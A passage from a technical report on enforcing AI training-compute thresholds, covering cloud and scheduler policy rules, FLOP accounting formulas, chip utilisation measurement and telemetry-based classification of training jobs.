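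An administrator would have to convert operations into minutes. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the limit is 10^25. With the first section's example chips at 40 percent utilisation, the remaining 2 × 10^24 FLOP comes to about 83 million accelerator-minutes. If the job achieved 50 percent, it could perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time and exceed the limit. Slurm also counts usage by account, while the laws count it by model. And many sites configure Slurm to discount old usage gradually so that teams share a machine fairly, which would make the total too low for legal purposes.

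Some computing centres run both Slurm and Kubernetes. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes Isambard-AI, a national AI supercomputer in Bristol, England, where Slurm still handles the largest jobs and Kubernetes serves specialised uses such as medical research on sensitive data. To set up Kubernetes, the team reserved a group of machines in Slurm so that it would send no user jobs to them. Slurm's records for those machines would show the reservation but not the jobs inside it. A compute total for the whole centre therefore has to combine records from both systems, and Watson and colleagues note that consistent accounting is difficult even for software designed to join the two schedulers.

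### What carries over and what needs rewriting

Kubernetes hides many differences between clouds and chips. An article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a test that connected NVIDIA A100s in Quebec and AMD MI300Xs in Atlanta to a control plane in Frankfurt and trained several models across the two sites. One admission rule could, in principle, have covered both sites. But each type of chip still needed its own manufacturer's software, and the team found that conflicting drivers and half-configured systems made preparing the machines messy. Kubernetes also lists the chips under different names, so a rule that counts only "nvidia.com/gpu" would count zero GPUs in a job that requests "amd.com/gpu".

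Each cloud has its own names for similar machines. A machine with eight H100s is a "p5.48xlarge" on AWS, a "Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5" on Azure and an "a3-highgpu-8g" on Google Cloud. A shared policy needs a table that translates each name into a chip type and number of chips, and someone has to update it whenever a cloud introduces a new machine. Until then, a list of approved machines blocks the new one, and a list of banned machines lets it through.

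Large training runs often use reserved capacity, and AWS provides more information for a compute rule when capacity is reserved than when machines are launched. The conditions for capacity reservations include the machine type, the number of machines, the end date and the length of the commitment. A policy engine could use these figures to calculate the most compute a reservation can supply. At full speed, 512 of the example chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so a model trained from scratch on that reservation could not reach 10^25 FLOP. AWS's policy language can compare each figure with a limit but can't multiply them, so a separate engine would have to do the calculation.

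Google rents out its TPUs in "slices", groups of chips with fast links between them. A rule that reads the number in a slice's name as its chip count would be wrong for the v5p generation, where the number counts processor cores. Each v5p chip has two cores, so a slice of 512 chips is named "v5p-1024". A rule written for ordinary virtual machines may not work for TPUs at all. Google Cloud's *Services that support custom constraints* explains that each service defines its own fields for these constraints and that some attributes are unavailable.

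In a managed training service, the customer submits a job, and the cloud chooses and starts the machines and can check the job directly. Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints* explains that a training request fails with an error if it breaks the customer's policy. On AWS, managed services can fall outside the customer's policy because they often act through "service-linked roles", and AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists actions taken with such a role's permissions as exceptions. A rule for managed training therefore belongs in the training service as well as in the policy for launching machines.

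With a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs its own operating system and scheduler. Admission rules run only if the customer uses Kubernetes, and the customer controls them. The provider can calculate an upper limit on compute from the contract, the number of servers and the rental dates, but to estimate actual use it needs whatever it can measure from outside the machines.

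### Re-evaluating the rule during the run

Admission happens once, so it can't catch a model that passes a threshold in the middle of a job. The 512 chips add about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the model starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate has a 10 percent margin of error, the Rego rule returns "no notice yet" on the first day. After about 62 days, the top of the error range passes the 10^25 threshold and the rule returns "refer to a person". The central estimate passes the threshold on day 113, but the rule doesn't return "notify" until about day 176, when the bottom of the error range passes it too. The job hasn't been changed during this time, so a system that checks only new or altered jobs would keep the first day's answer.

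A program should update the total and call the engine again more often on larger clusters. Once a day is enough for 512 chips, because they add less than 0.2 percent of the threshold in that time. A cluster with 100,000 of these chips would add more than a third of the threshold in a day. With hourly checks, it would add only about 1.4 percent between checks, much less than a 10 percent measurement error.

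The clouds' own repeat checks don't solve the problem. According to Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources*, Azure re-evaluates every assigned policy once every 24 hours, but each check only compares a resource's properties with the rule. A machine has the same size and location on day 113 as on day one, so the result would change only if another program had updated a label with the new compute status. On Google Cloud, a new policy doesn't affect existing resources until someone changes them.

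An engine can also give an early warning when the job starts if the request includes the job's planned length. If the developer plans to run the 512 chips for 120 days, the forecast total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. That forecast could start the EU's two-week deadline long before day 113. The later checks would show whether the forecast still holds.

### Pausing a job or only reporting it

Current compute laws set no cap, so reporting, rather than pausing the job, is the right default for an automated system. A late notice can be corrected, but a wrongful pause of this job would idle 512 chips, wasting more than 12,000 chip-hours a day, and the developer would lose any work done since the model was last saved. With a 10 percent margin of error, some pauses would stop models that were still below the threshold.

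Pausing makes more sense for a cap or a ban on certain customers, since a report sent after the computation has finished doesn't undo it. The launch controls described above can't pause a running job by themselves, because they act on requests. Another program has to call the cloud's command for stopping machines or tell the scheduler to suspend the job. For a cap, that program should act far enough below the limit to allow for error in the estimate and for the compute the job will use before the next check.

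The engine could also take intermediate steps, such as letting the current job finish but refusing extra machines, or holding the next job until the developer files an overdue notice. The clouds' tools also allow a trial period. Google has a "dry run" mode for testing a policy, and Microsoft advises customers to begin with a setting that only records violations, partly because a blocking rule can disrupt automated systems that add machines as demand grows. A new compute rule should start in a trial mode like these, so the operator can see how many legitimate jobs it would have stopped.

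### Who runs the engine

Most of these tools are designed to let a customer control its own staff, so the customer's own administrators can override them. AWS service control policies don't restrict users in the customer's management account, the top account of its organisation. AWS also warns that disabling service control policies detaches all of them at once, and that re-enabling them restores only a default policy that allows everything. On Azure, a user with the Owner role has full rights over policies. On Google Cloud, an administrator can replace an inherited policy at a lower level. A developer can still use these tools to make sure it files its notices on time, but they give a regulator little assurance because the company that must report can switch off the check.

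When the provider runs the engine, the customer's administrators can't switch it off. Quotas already work this way, and AWS has begun doing the same with policies. In an account setup now in limited release, AWS manages the service control policies itself, and project users can't change them. One policy, named "BlockOrgEscape", denies actions such as closing the account. It doesn't concern training compute, but it shows that a large cloud can impose a rule that its customers can't override. The provider can still change the rule, and a provider that trains models itself still has the conflict of interest described in the first section. Signed proof of which software is running, covered in a later section, could let an outsider check that the provider hasn't replaced the engine.

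A regulator could instead run the engine and have each cloud send it records. Every provider would then get the same interpretation of the law on the same day, and an organisation that doesn't sell compute or train models would make the decision. But the regulator would hold commercially sensitive data about every large training run. If the clouds needed its answer before starting a job, one failure could block new jobs on all of them. The compute laws described earlier don't set up such a service. A more practical division of work would have the regulator publish the rule and its test cases, the provider run them, and an independent auditor repeat a sample of decisions from the stored records. The auditor would also need to check the original usage data, because even a correct engine gives wrong answers if it receives false records.

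### Outages, stale rules and exceptions

Kubernetes administrators must decide in advance what happens when a webhook such as Gatekeeper doesn't respond. Under the "Fail" setting, the API server refuses every request the webhook was supposed to check, including harmless ones, while under "Ignore" it lets them all through unchecked. "Fail" suits a ban on certain customers. "Ignore" is usually better for a reporting duty, because the next daily check can pick up a job that started during an outage. Gatekeeper also has an audit function, which Ali and colleagues describe as a way to find violations that predate a rule.

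New rules also take time to take effect. Google Cloud says that a new policy can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Microsoft says that a new Azure policy applies after about five minutes, but it sets no time by which a large evaluation must finish. These delays hardly matter for a total that builds up over months, but they matter more when a government bans a customer with immediate effect.

Some failures are harder to notice. According to Microsoft, Azure Policy can give wrong or missing results when the policy language doesn't recognise a property name or when permission to read the resource is missing. A compute engine should treat such gaps as missing data and send them to a person. AWS documents a problem with a rule that requires a particular type of storage disk. The rule checks the disk's type before a modification, so it doesn't stop someone from converting an approved disk into another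 type. Anyone who adapts these tools for compute rules needs to test changes to existing resources as well as new requests.

Exceptions accumulate too. Azure allows up to 1,000 exemptions at each level of an organisation, and up to 400 exclusions for each assigned policy. Many are justified, such as those that keep a managed service working, but they still need maintenance. One policy on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, blocks launches from a customer's own machine images but allows images from three AWS accounts, identified by number. If AWS started using a fourth account, the policy would block a legitimate service until someone updated the list. Each exception to a compute rule should therefore name the person who approved it and expire on a set date, and the jobs that use it should still count towards the model's total.

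## Counting operations on different chips

The fourteen-line rule in the second section needs a compute total, but no chip records how many operations went into a particular model. Someone has to estimate the total, a task Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. One standard method starts from the chips and another starts from the model.

### The two standard formulas

The hardware-based formula multiplies four numbers:

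training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is again the share of peak speed that the job achieves. The European Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

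The model-based formula doesn't involve the chips at all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, another of the Commission's examples, therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

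The factor of six is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the short formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. The study recommends a detailed formula if most of the training texts are longer than about 100,000 tokens.

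The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The margin is wide partly because developers often have to estimate the total before training ends. The Commission also expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Thirty percent is about the typical gap between the two formulas. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer with full records should do better than outsiders working from published figures. Near the threshold, though, the choice of formula could still determine whether a notice is due.

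Erben and colleagues recommend calculating both figures and taking their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower one. A regulator would learn more from seeing both, because a large gap suggests that one of the inputs is wrong. If a regulator must choose one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based formula, which works with any training technique and reveals less about the model. It is also easier for an outsider to check, because a cloud can confirm how many chips it rented out and for how long, but normally has no record of the model's parameters or training tokens.

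### One model, two providers

Suppose a developer trains a model in two stages, first on NVIDIA chips from Provider A and then on Google chips from Provider B.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,000 H100s | 8,000 TPU v5ps |
| Time | 45 days (3.89 million seconds) | 50 days (4.32 million seconds) |
| Peak speed of one chip | 989 TFLOP/s | 459 TFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
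| Training compute | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The total is about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, 25% above the EU threshold, although neither provider alone supplied 10^25. The model-based formula gives the same total for a dense model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10.4 trillion tokens.

With a 30 percent margin of error, the true total could be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.62 × 10^25. The threshold falls within that range, so the code in the second section would refer the case to a person. A margin below 20 percent would settle the matter by putting the whole range above the threshold. The developer should probably notify the Commission in any case, since its best estimate is above the threshold.

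Nearly all the uncertainty comes from utilisation. The invoices show the number of chips and the rental dates, and the manufacturers publish the peak speeds. At full speed, the two rentals could supply 3.12 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model passes the threshold if average utilisation is above 32 percent. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent utilisation. That range puts the total between 0.62 × 10^25 and 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP.

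### What a provider can estimate from its own records

Heim and colleagues describe two kinds of "compute budget" that a provider can calculate for a customer. A theoretical budget multiplies the speed of the rented chips by the rental time, using data the provider already has for billing. An empirical budget uses measurements from the machines, such as how busy the chips were.

The theoretical budget is most useful as a ceiling, like the one for reserved capacity in the previous section. In the two-provider example, the ceilings are 1.54 × 10^25 operations for Provider A and 1.59 × 10^25 for Provider B. Each provider supplied well under 10^25 operations, but neither could rule out from its invoices that the 10^25 threshold had been crossed.

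A provider can assume a typical utilisation to lower its upper estimate of operations, but the assumption may be badly wrong. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared training software on identical hardware and found that one package, even with its best settings, could run up to three times slower than another.

Budgets are also hard to compare across clouds because, as Heim and colleagues noted in 2024, no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and bills usage. Clouds might differ, for example, in whether a "chip-hour" includes time when a machine was idle or under repair.

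For an empirical budget, the provider can measure chip activity, memory traffic, data moving between machines and power draw. Power draw is the roughest guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper limit on the operations used for one model, because the customer may have used some of them for other work. The next section covers how a provider might tell training from other jobs.

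### Several peak speeds for the same chip

A chip's specifications usually list more than one peak speed. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for users of a university cluster, gives 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. According to a note on the page, this figure is "with sparsity" and the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity lets the chip skip half the multiplications when half of the model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern, and the higher figure includes the skipped multiplications.

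Ordinary dense training doesn't use this feature, so 989 TFLOP/s is the correct peak for Provider A. Using 1,979 TFLOP/s would put Provider A's stage alone at 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would seem to have crossed the threshold before using any TPUs. For a model that does use sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, for which the peak is still 989 TFLOP/s.

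The name of a chip isn't always enough to determine its peak speed either. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for the SXM version of the H100, while the PCIe version, which fits into a standard expansion slot, has a BF16 peak of about 757 TFLOP/s. Google's peak of 459 TFLOP/s for the TPU v5p is also for BF16.

An estimate that leaves out the peak speed is hard to check. Heim and colleagues wrote that about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation would reach 10^26 operations. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Their figure implies a peak of roughly 630 TFLOP/s, which matches neither version of the H100 in BF16. A compute record should therefore state the exact chip model, the number format and the peak speed.

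### NVIDIA's measure of utilisation

Developers usually calculate utilisation by working out how many operations their model requires and dividing by the number the chips could have performed at full speed. The calculation depends on a formula written for the particular model, and many teams don't report the result. A review of NVIDIA's internal clusters found that it was reported for only about 20 percent of workloads.

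Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, present an alternative that NVIDIA already uses to find inefficient jobs. Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) needs two readings from the chip and no information about the model:

OFU = Tensor Core activity × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Tensor Cores are the parts of an NVIDIA chip that multiply matrices, which accounts for almost all the arithmetic in training. Their activity is the share of clock cycles in which they are working. The second term is needed because the chip slows its clock to control heat and power, which reduces the number of operations per second. If the Tensor Cores are active in 30 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 1,525 MHz instead of 1,830 MHz, the H100's maximum for this work, OFU is 25 percent.

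NVIDIA's monitoring software can take both readings without changing the customer's job. In tests on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, OFU typically differed from the true utilisation by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Real training jobs gave messier results. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with developer-reported utilisation for 608 jobs on H100s. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.78 after they removed 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted the operations. The miscounts were real, but the team found them by examining the jobs where the two measures disagreed most, so removing those jobs was bound to improve the correlation.

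The two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points per job, a large error when average utilisation is only 25 percent. They agreed much more closely on the largest jobs, which matter most for a compute threshold. For jobs with at least 768 chips, the average difference in each size group was about 2 to 12 percent of the reported utilisation, well inside the EU's 30 percent margin. All 608 jobs came from one research group using one training package, so the measures might not agree as closely on other developers' jobs.

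The 25 percent average also shows that assuming 40 percent is risky. At 25 percent, the two-provider total would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Utilisation can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to the model. In one 256-chip job, removing a leftover debugging setting raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

OFU correlates more strongly with the developer's figure when averaged over longer periods. In a separate training effort on 6,144 newer GB200 chips, the correlation was 0.72 from moment to moment but 0.98 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged each job. Compute accounting needs only the average, because short-term errors partly cancel out over weeks of training.

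### A job reported at 54 percent

One of the miscounted jobs used 288 chips and reported 54.27 percent utilisation, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet. Its OFU was only 25.58 percent. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to them. The training software's formula left out this compression and overstated the model's operations about threefold.

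After the correction, the reported utilisation fell to 18.45 percent. The OFU reading had exposed the mistake, but a compute total based on OFU would still have been 39 percent higher than one based on the corrected formula, a gap larger than the EU margin allows. In a case like this, a regulator would need to know what extra work the chips were doing.

This mistake made the developer's total too high. A formula that left out part of a model would make the total too low and could hide the fact that the developer had crossed a threshold. Comparing the developer's figure with a hardware reading can reveal either error, if someone other than the developer can see the reading.

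### Work that the chip performs but the formula leaves out

Padding causes a small difference in operation counts. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks, so software fills any partly empty block with zeros, and the chip processes those too. With blocks 128 numbers wide, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix becomes 1,024 by 1,024, and multiplying two of them takes about 7 percent more operations. Pedersen and colleagues measured average padding of 2 to 3 percent for large matrices that fit the blocks well and about 5 percent for large matrices that didn't. Padding can exceed 50 percent for very small matrices, but large models rarely use them.

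Recomputation changes the operation count much more. Training produces many intermediate results that the backward pass needs, but developers often discard them to save memory and calculate them again later. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, so the chip performs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more.

The Commission says developers need not count recomputation, but a chip's activity counter can't separate it from other work, so a total based on the counter will be too high. Suppose the 40 percent utilisation in the two-provider example came from hardware counters and both stages used full recomputation. Only three quarters of the operations would count, and the total would fall from 1.25 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

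A case at NVIDIA shows how this could cause confusion. The developer of a model for generating images and videos reported 26 percent utilisation, while OFU was 34 percent. The developer's formula left out recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33 percent. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as a correction, which makes sense for measuring how heavily the chips were used, but the original 26 percent was more useful under the EU's counting method. Compute records should therefore indicate whether their totals include recomputation.

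### Parameters that a token doesn't use

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. Suppose one has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Applying the factor of six to all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the EU threshold, while applying it to only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

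Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. The Commission's short formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models. For other designs, its general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Code that applied the short formula to every model would therefore send some false notices.

The operation count also needs adjusting for models with frozen parameters, which developers leave unchanged when they add abilities to an existing model. A frozen parameter still takes part in the calculations but isn't updated, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for it instead of six.

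The hardware-based formula needs none of these adjustments for inactive or frozen parameters, because it is based on how busy the chips are, and skipped operations don't add to that. Its main difficulty is the number format.

### Whether a 4-bit operation should count like a 16-bit one

BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips can process them faster. In theory, halving the length doubles the speed, so a chip that supports FP4 should perform four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16. For large matrices on the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 3.4 times.

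Equally busy chips of the same type have the same OFU regardless of number format. This helps operators find idle chips, but they can't calculate total operations from OFU alone. An H100 at 40 percent OFU performs about 396 trillion operations per second in BF16 and twice as many in FP8.

When a job mixes formats, the provider also needs to know what share of the operations used each one. Pedersen and colleagues use these shares to calculate an "effective peak." If half of an H100's operations are in BF16 and half are in FP8, the effective peak is about 1,319 TFLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would be 1,484, about 12 percent too high, because the chip spends more time on the slower half. If nobody can separate two formats running on the same chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the format with fewer bits, which may overstate the total.

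The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who trains in a lower-precision format can reach the threshold much sooner. A run that would take 60 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in BF16 could get there in about 18 days on the same chips in FP4, if the whole job ran 3.4 times as fast. Actual jobs may gain less. When the team with 6,144 GB200s switched from a mix of formats to BF16 alone, the number of operations per second stayed about the same.

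Erben and colleagues support counting operations equally regardless of precision because the thresholds are meant to identify capable models. They report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If precision hardly affects what a model learns from each operation, lawmakers have little reason to give less weight to operations in shorter formats.

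However, the comparison between 32 and 16 bits is weak evidence about FP4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a model might need more training to make up for the lost precision. Counting operations equally at every precision would then exaggerate the abilities of FP4 models.

Equal counting is a better rule for now than weighting each operation by its length in bits, which would count an FP4 operation as a quarter of a BF16 one. US export controls use bit length in a similar way to compare chips, as a later section explains. But if a developer could train a nearly identical model in FP4, weighting would raise its effective threshold from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 operations. Weighting would also require a reliable breakdown by format in every record. Developers should still keep that breakdown where they can, so that regulators can revise the weights if evidence on FP4 training justifies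 it.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six could fall to 0.16 for models with one-bit weights, which would cut the total for the earlier 200-billion-parameter example from 1.25 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This exception is questionable because the discount comes from a comparison of energy use, and using less energy doesn't necessarily mean performing fewer operations. A regulator that accepted the discount would no longer be counting operations equally.

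### What each manufacturer's tools measure

Every major manufacturer offers tools that show how heavily its chips are being used, but the tools measure different things. Monitoring tools run continuously and give a few summary figures. Profilers record much more detail, usually for a short period, and can slow the job down.

| Manufacturer | Main measurements | Who can normally see them | What a compute total still needs |
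|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Tensor Core activity and clock speed; profilers can count operations by format | Whoever runs the monitoring software on the server; the job's owner for profiling | Number format and matching peak speed |
| AMD | Overall chip activity and clock speed; profilers can count matrix operations by format | The server's operator; the job's owner for profiling | Profiler counts scaled up to the whole run |
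| Google | Operations performed as a share of the TPU's maximum | The customer, through Google's cloud monitoring; Google as operator | Peak speed and a breakdown by format |
| Amazon | How busy each Trainium core is; a profiler gives more detail | The customer, through Amazon's Neuron tools; Amazon as operator | A conversion from busy time to operations |
| Huawei | How busy the Ascend chip's AI cores are; a profiler can separate some formats | The server's operator; the job's owner for profiling | A conversion from busy time to operations |

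Two chips that both show 60 percent utilisation can have done very different amounts of work. One figure might mean that the chip performed 60 percent of its maximum number of operations, while the other might mean that a core was busy 60 percent of the time, even if it spent much of that time on something other than matrix multiplication. A shared record should therefore name the tool and the measurement, not just give a field called "utilisation".

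Access to readings depends on the manufacturer and the kind of rental. Google and Amazon design their own chips and run the data centres that rent them out, so they are well placed to collect readings. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips to many clouds, and each cloud decides what to monitor. On a bare-metal server, the customer may be the only one able to run the monitoring software, which could leave the provider with only power and network measurements.

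A regulator could make the readings comparable by testing each kind of chip on work of known size. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 takes about 1.1 trillion operations on any chip. The regulator could run this multiplication millions of times and compare the tool's reading with the known total to work out how to convert readings into operations. Pedersen and colleagues ran similar tests on the H100 and GB200, using matrices of many sizes and several number formats. The regulator would need to repeat the test for other manufacturers' chips and each new generation.

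### GPU and TPU traces

A trace is a timeline of what each chip did during a job, and it provides more evidence than a single utilisation figure. CCL-Bench, the public benchmark from Ding and colleagues, collects traces from different kinds of hardware so that researchers can compare them.

For jobs written with PyTorch, the benchmark uses Kineto, which supports NVIDIA and AMD GPUs among others. Its traces list the operations in the model, the small programs that each operation starts on the chip, and the time of every event. For TPUs, the benchmark uses XProf, which records events from XLA, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. XLA often merges several steps into one, so a single event in a TPU trace may correspond to several in a GPU trace. A program that counted matrix multiplications by searching for specific event names would need a separate version for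 each type of trace.

Neither kind of trace records everything needed for compute accounting. Kineto leaves out some hardware counters, so contributors may need to add a trace from another NVIDIA tool. Ding and colleagues also require a "workload card" that lists the model, number format, batch size, text length, and type and number of chips. A timeline can show that a multiplication took two milliseconds, but software needs details like those on the card to work out how many operations the model required.

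Contributors to the benchmark submit evidence, and separate programs calculate the results from it. If one of those programs is wrong, the maintainers withdraw it, flag the affected results and recalculate them from the stored traces. A regulator could ask developers to keep their evidence in the same way. If someone discovered a mistake like the one in the 288-chip job, developers could then correct their old totals without repeating any training.

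Developers would have good reason to withhold the traces, which can reveal how a model works and how the company trains it. CCL-Bench avoids much of this problem by using models whose weights are already public. For a commercial model, an auditor could run the counting program on the developer's premises, and the traces would stay there. Because a trace usually covers only a few training steps, the auditor would also need the training logs to see how many steps the full run took.

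## Recognising training from outside the job

A cloud provider might know exactly how busy 4,000 rented chips were for 45 days without knowing whether they were used to train one large model, train twenty small ones or answer questions from the public. Heim and colleagues use the term "workload classification" for identifying which kind of job is running.

Cloud providers design their services so that they can't normally inspect or keep a customer's code, data or training settings, even though the code would show whether a job is training. They look at customer data only when they have permission, need to keep the machines running or are legally required to. Providers therefore have to infer the kind of job from billing records and the hardware measurements described in the previous section. In six interviews, Heim and colleagues learned that providers often already collect such measurements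 to understand customers' jobs and improve their services.

### Physical signs of training

Inference uses only the forward pass described in the previous section. Training adds a backward pass, which computes corrections to the model's parameters, and then an optimizer update, which applies them. The chip spends much of the update moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

Training on many chips produces another pattern, because the chips compute at the same time, stop to exchange their corrections, and then compute again. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new data-centre power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when the exchange begins. A job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite fluctuations of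 tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

Chips that handle separate inference requests don't need to exchange corrections. Each request starts with a short burst of heavy computation while the model processes the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits this stage more than computing speed does. Requests arrive at irregular times. A public chatbot exchanges data with the internet all day, whereas Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have little outside traffic.

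No single sign is conclusive. Fine-tuning on one chip involves no exchange between chips, a large batch of inference can run in a regular cycle, and reinforcement learning includes long stretches that resemble inference, as the next section explains.

### A classifier that uses nine readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether ordinary chip readings are enough to recognise training. NVIDIA's management software supplied nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job. An earlier method that relied on a profiler added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, far too much for a commercial cloud.

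The test covered 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, six built for data centres and three for consumers. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters.

The classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees, each applying a series of simple tests to the data. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on 30-second stretches from runs it had not learned from, and it classified 98.2 percent correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of the stretches that came from training (its recall) and mistook 3.06 percent of the others for training (its false-positive rate). Five-second stretches gave almost the same accuracy. Accuracy falls when users disguise their work.

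Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy could become a more important sign of training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a provider doesn't normally know how many tokens a job processes, and a chip busy with inference can also draw a lot of power. Energy is therefore more useful when combined with the other readings.

The experiment was far smaller than the jobs that compute laws cover. It used about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes per run, and no run used more than eight chips. Larger jobs may be easier to classify, since Rahman and Tajdari found that training across several chips left more signs than training on one. However, nobody has published a test on thousands of chips.

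Heim and colleagues had already raised a related concern about earlier classifiers, some of which were about 95 percent accurate. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, while real customers use more varied software and data. This concern also applies to the newer test. The results also assume that the readings are genuine, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use.

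### Why most flags could be wrong

When training is rare, even a 3 percent false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier's error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs, along with 3.06 percent of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct.

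| Training jobs among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39 percent of their classifier's flags were correct, but 62 percent of the runs they tested were training. A cloud provider with a different mix of jobs can't expect the same result. If only 1 percent of its jobs were training, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11 percent, nearly 30 times lower than theirs, for nine flags in ten to be correct.

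The easiest improvement is to ignore small jobs. Eight H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform only about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the EU's higher threshold. Suppose billing records show that only 200 jobs are large enough to matter, including all 100 training jobs. The classifier would still find 99 of the training jobs but raise only about three false flags. The provider should base this filter on each customer's total use, because a developer can split one model's training across many jobs.

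The calculation treats a 30-second result as if it described a whole job, which a real system can't do. A day-long job that isn't training contains 2,880 such stretches, and at the published error rate about 88 of them would be misclassified as training. A system that flagged a job at the first alarm would therefore flag almost everything. Requiring most of the day to look like training would remove scattered mistakes, but it wouldn't help with a physics simulation that resembles training all day. Nobody knows how common such jobs are on commercial clouds, so a provider should measure the error rate for whole jobs on its own machines before relying on the classifier.

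The classifier produces a probability, so the provider can also choose how high it must be to flag a job. A higher threshold gives fewer false flags but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and a cloud provider to choose a higher one, to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A law requiring classification would therefore need to state which kind of mistake matters more.

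Whatever the setting, a flag should start an inquiry and shouldn't by itself pause a job or trigger a notice. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. A reviewer could first check the provider's own records for the number of chips, the network between them and how long they were rented. This should resolve many false flags without anyone contacting the customer. For the rest, the provider could ask the customer what the job was.

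### Measuring power at the chip

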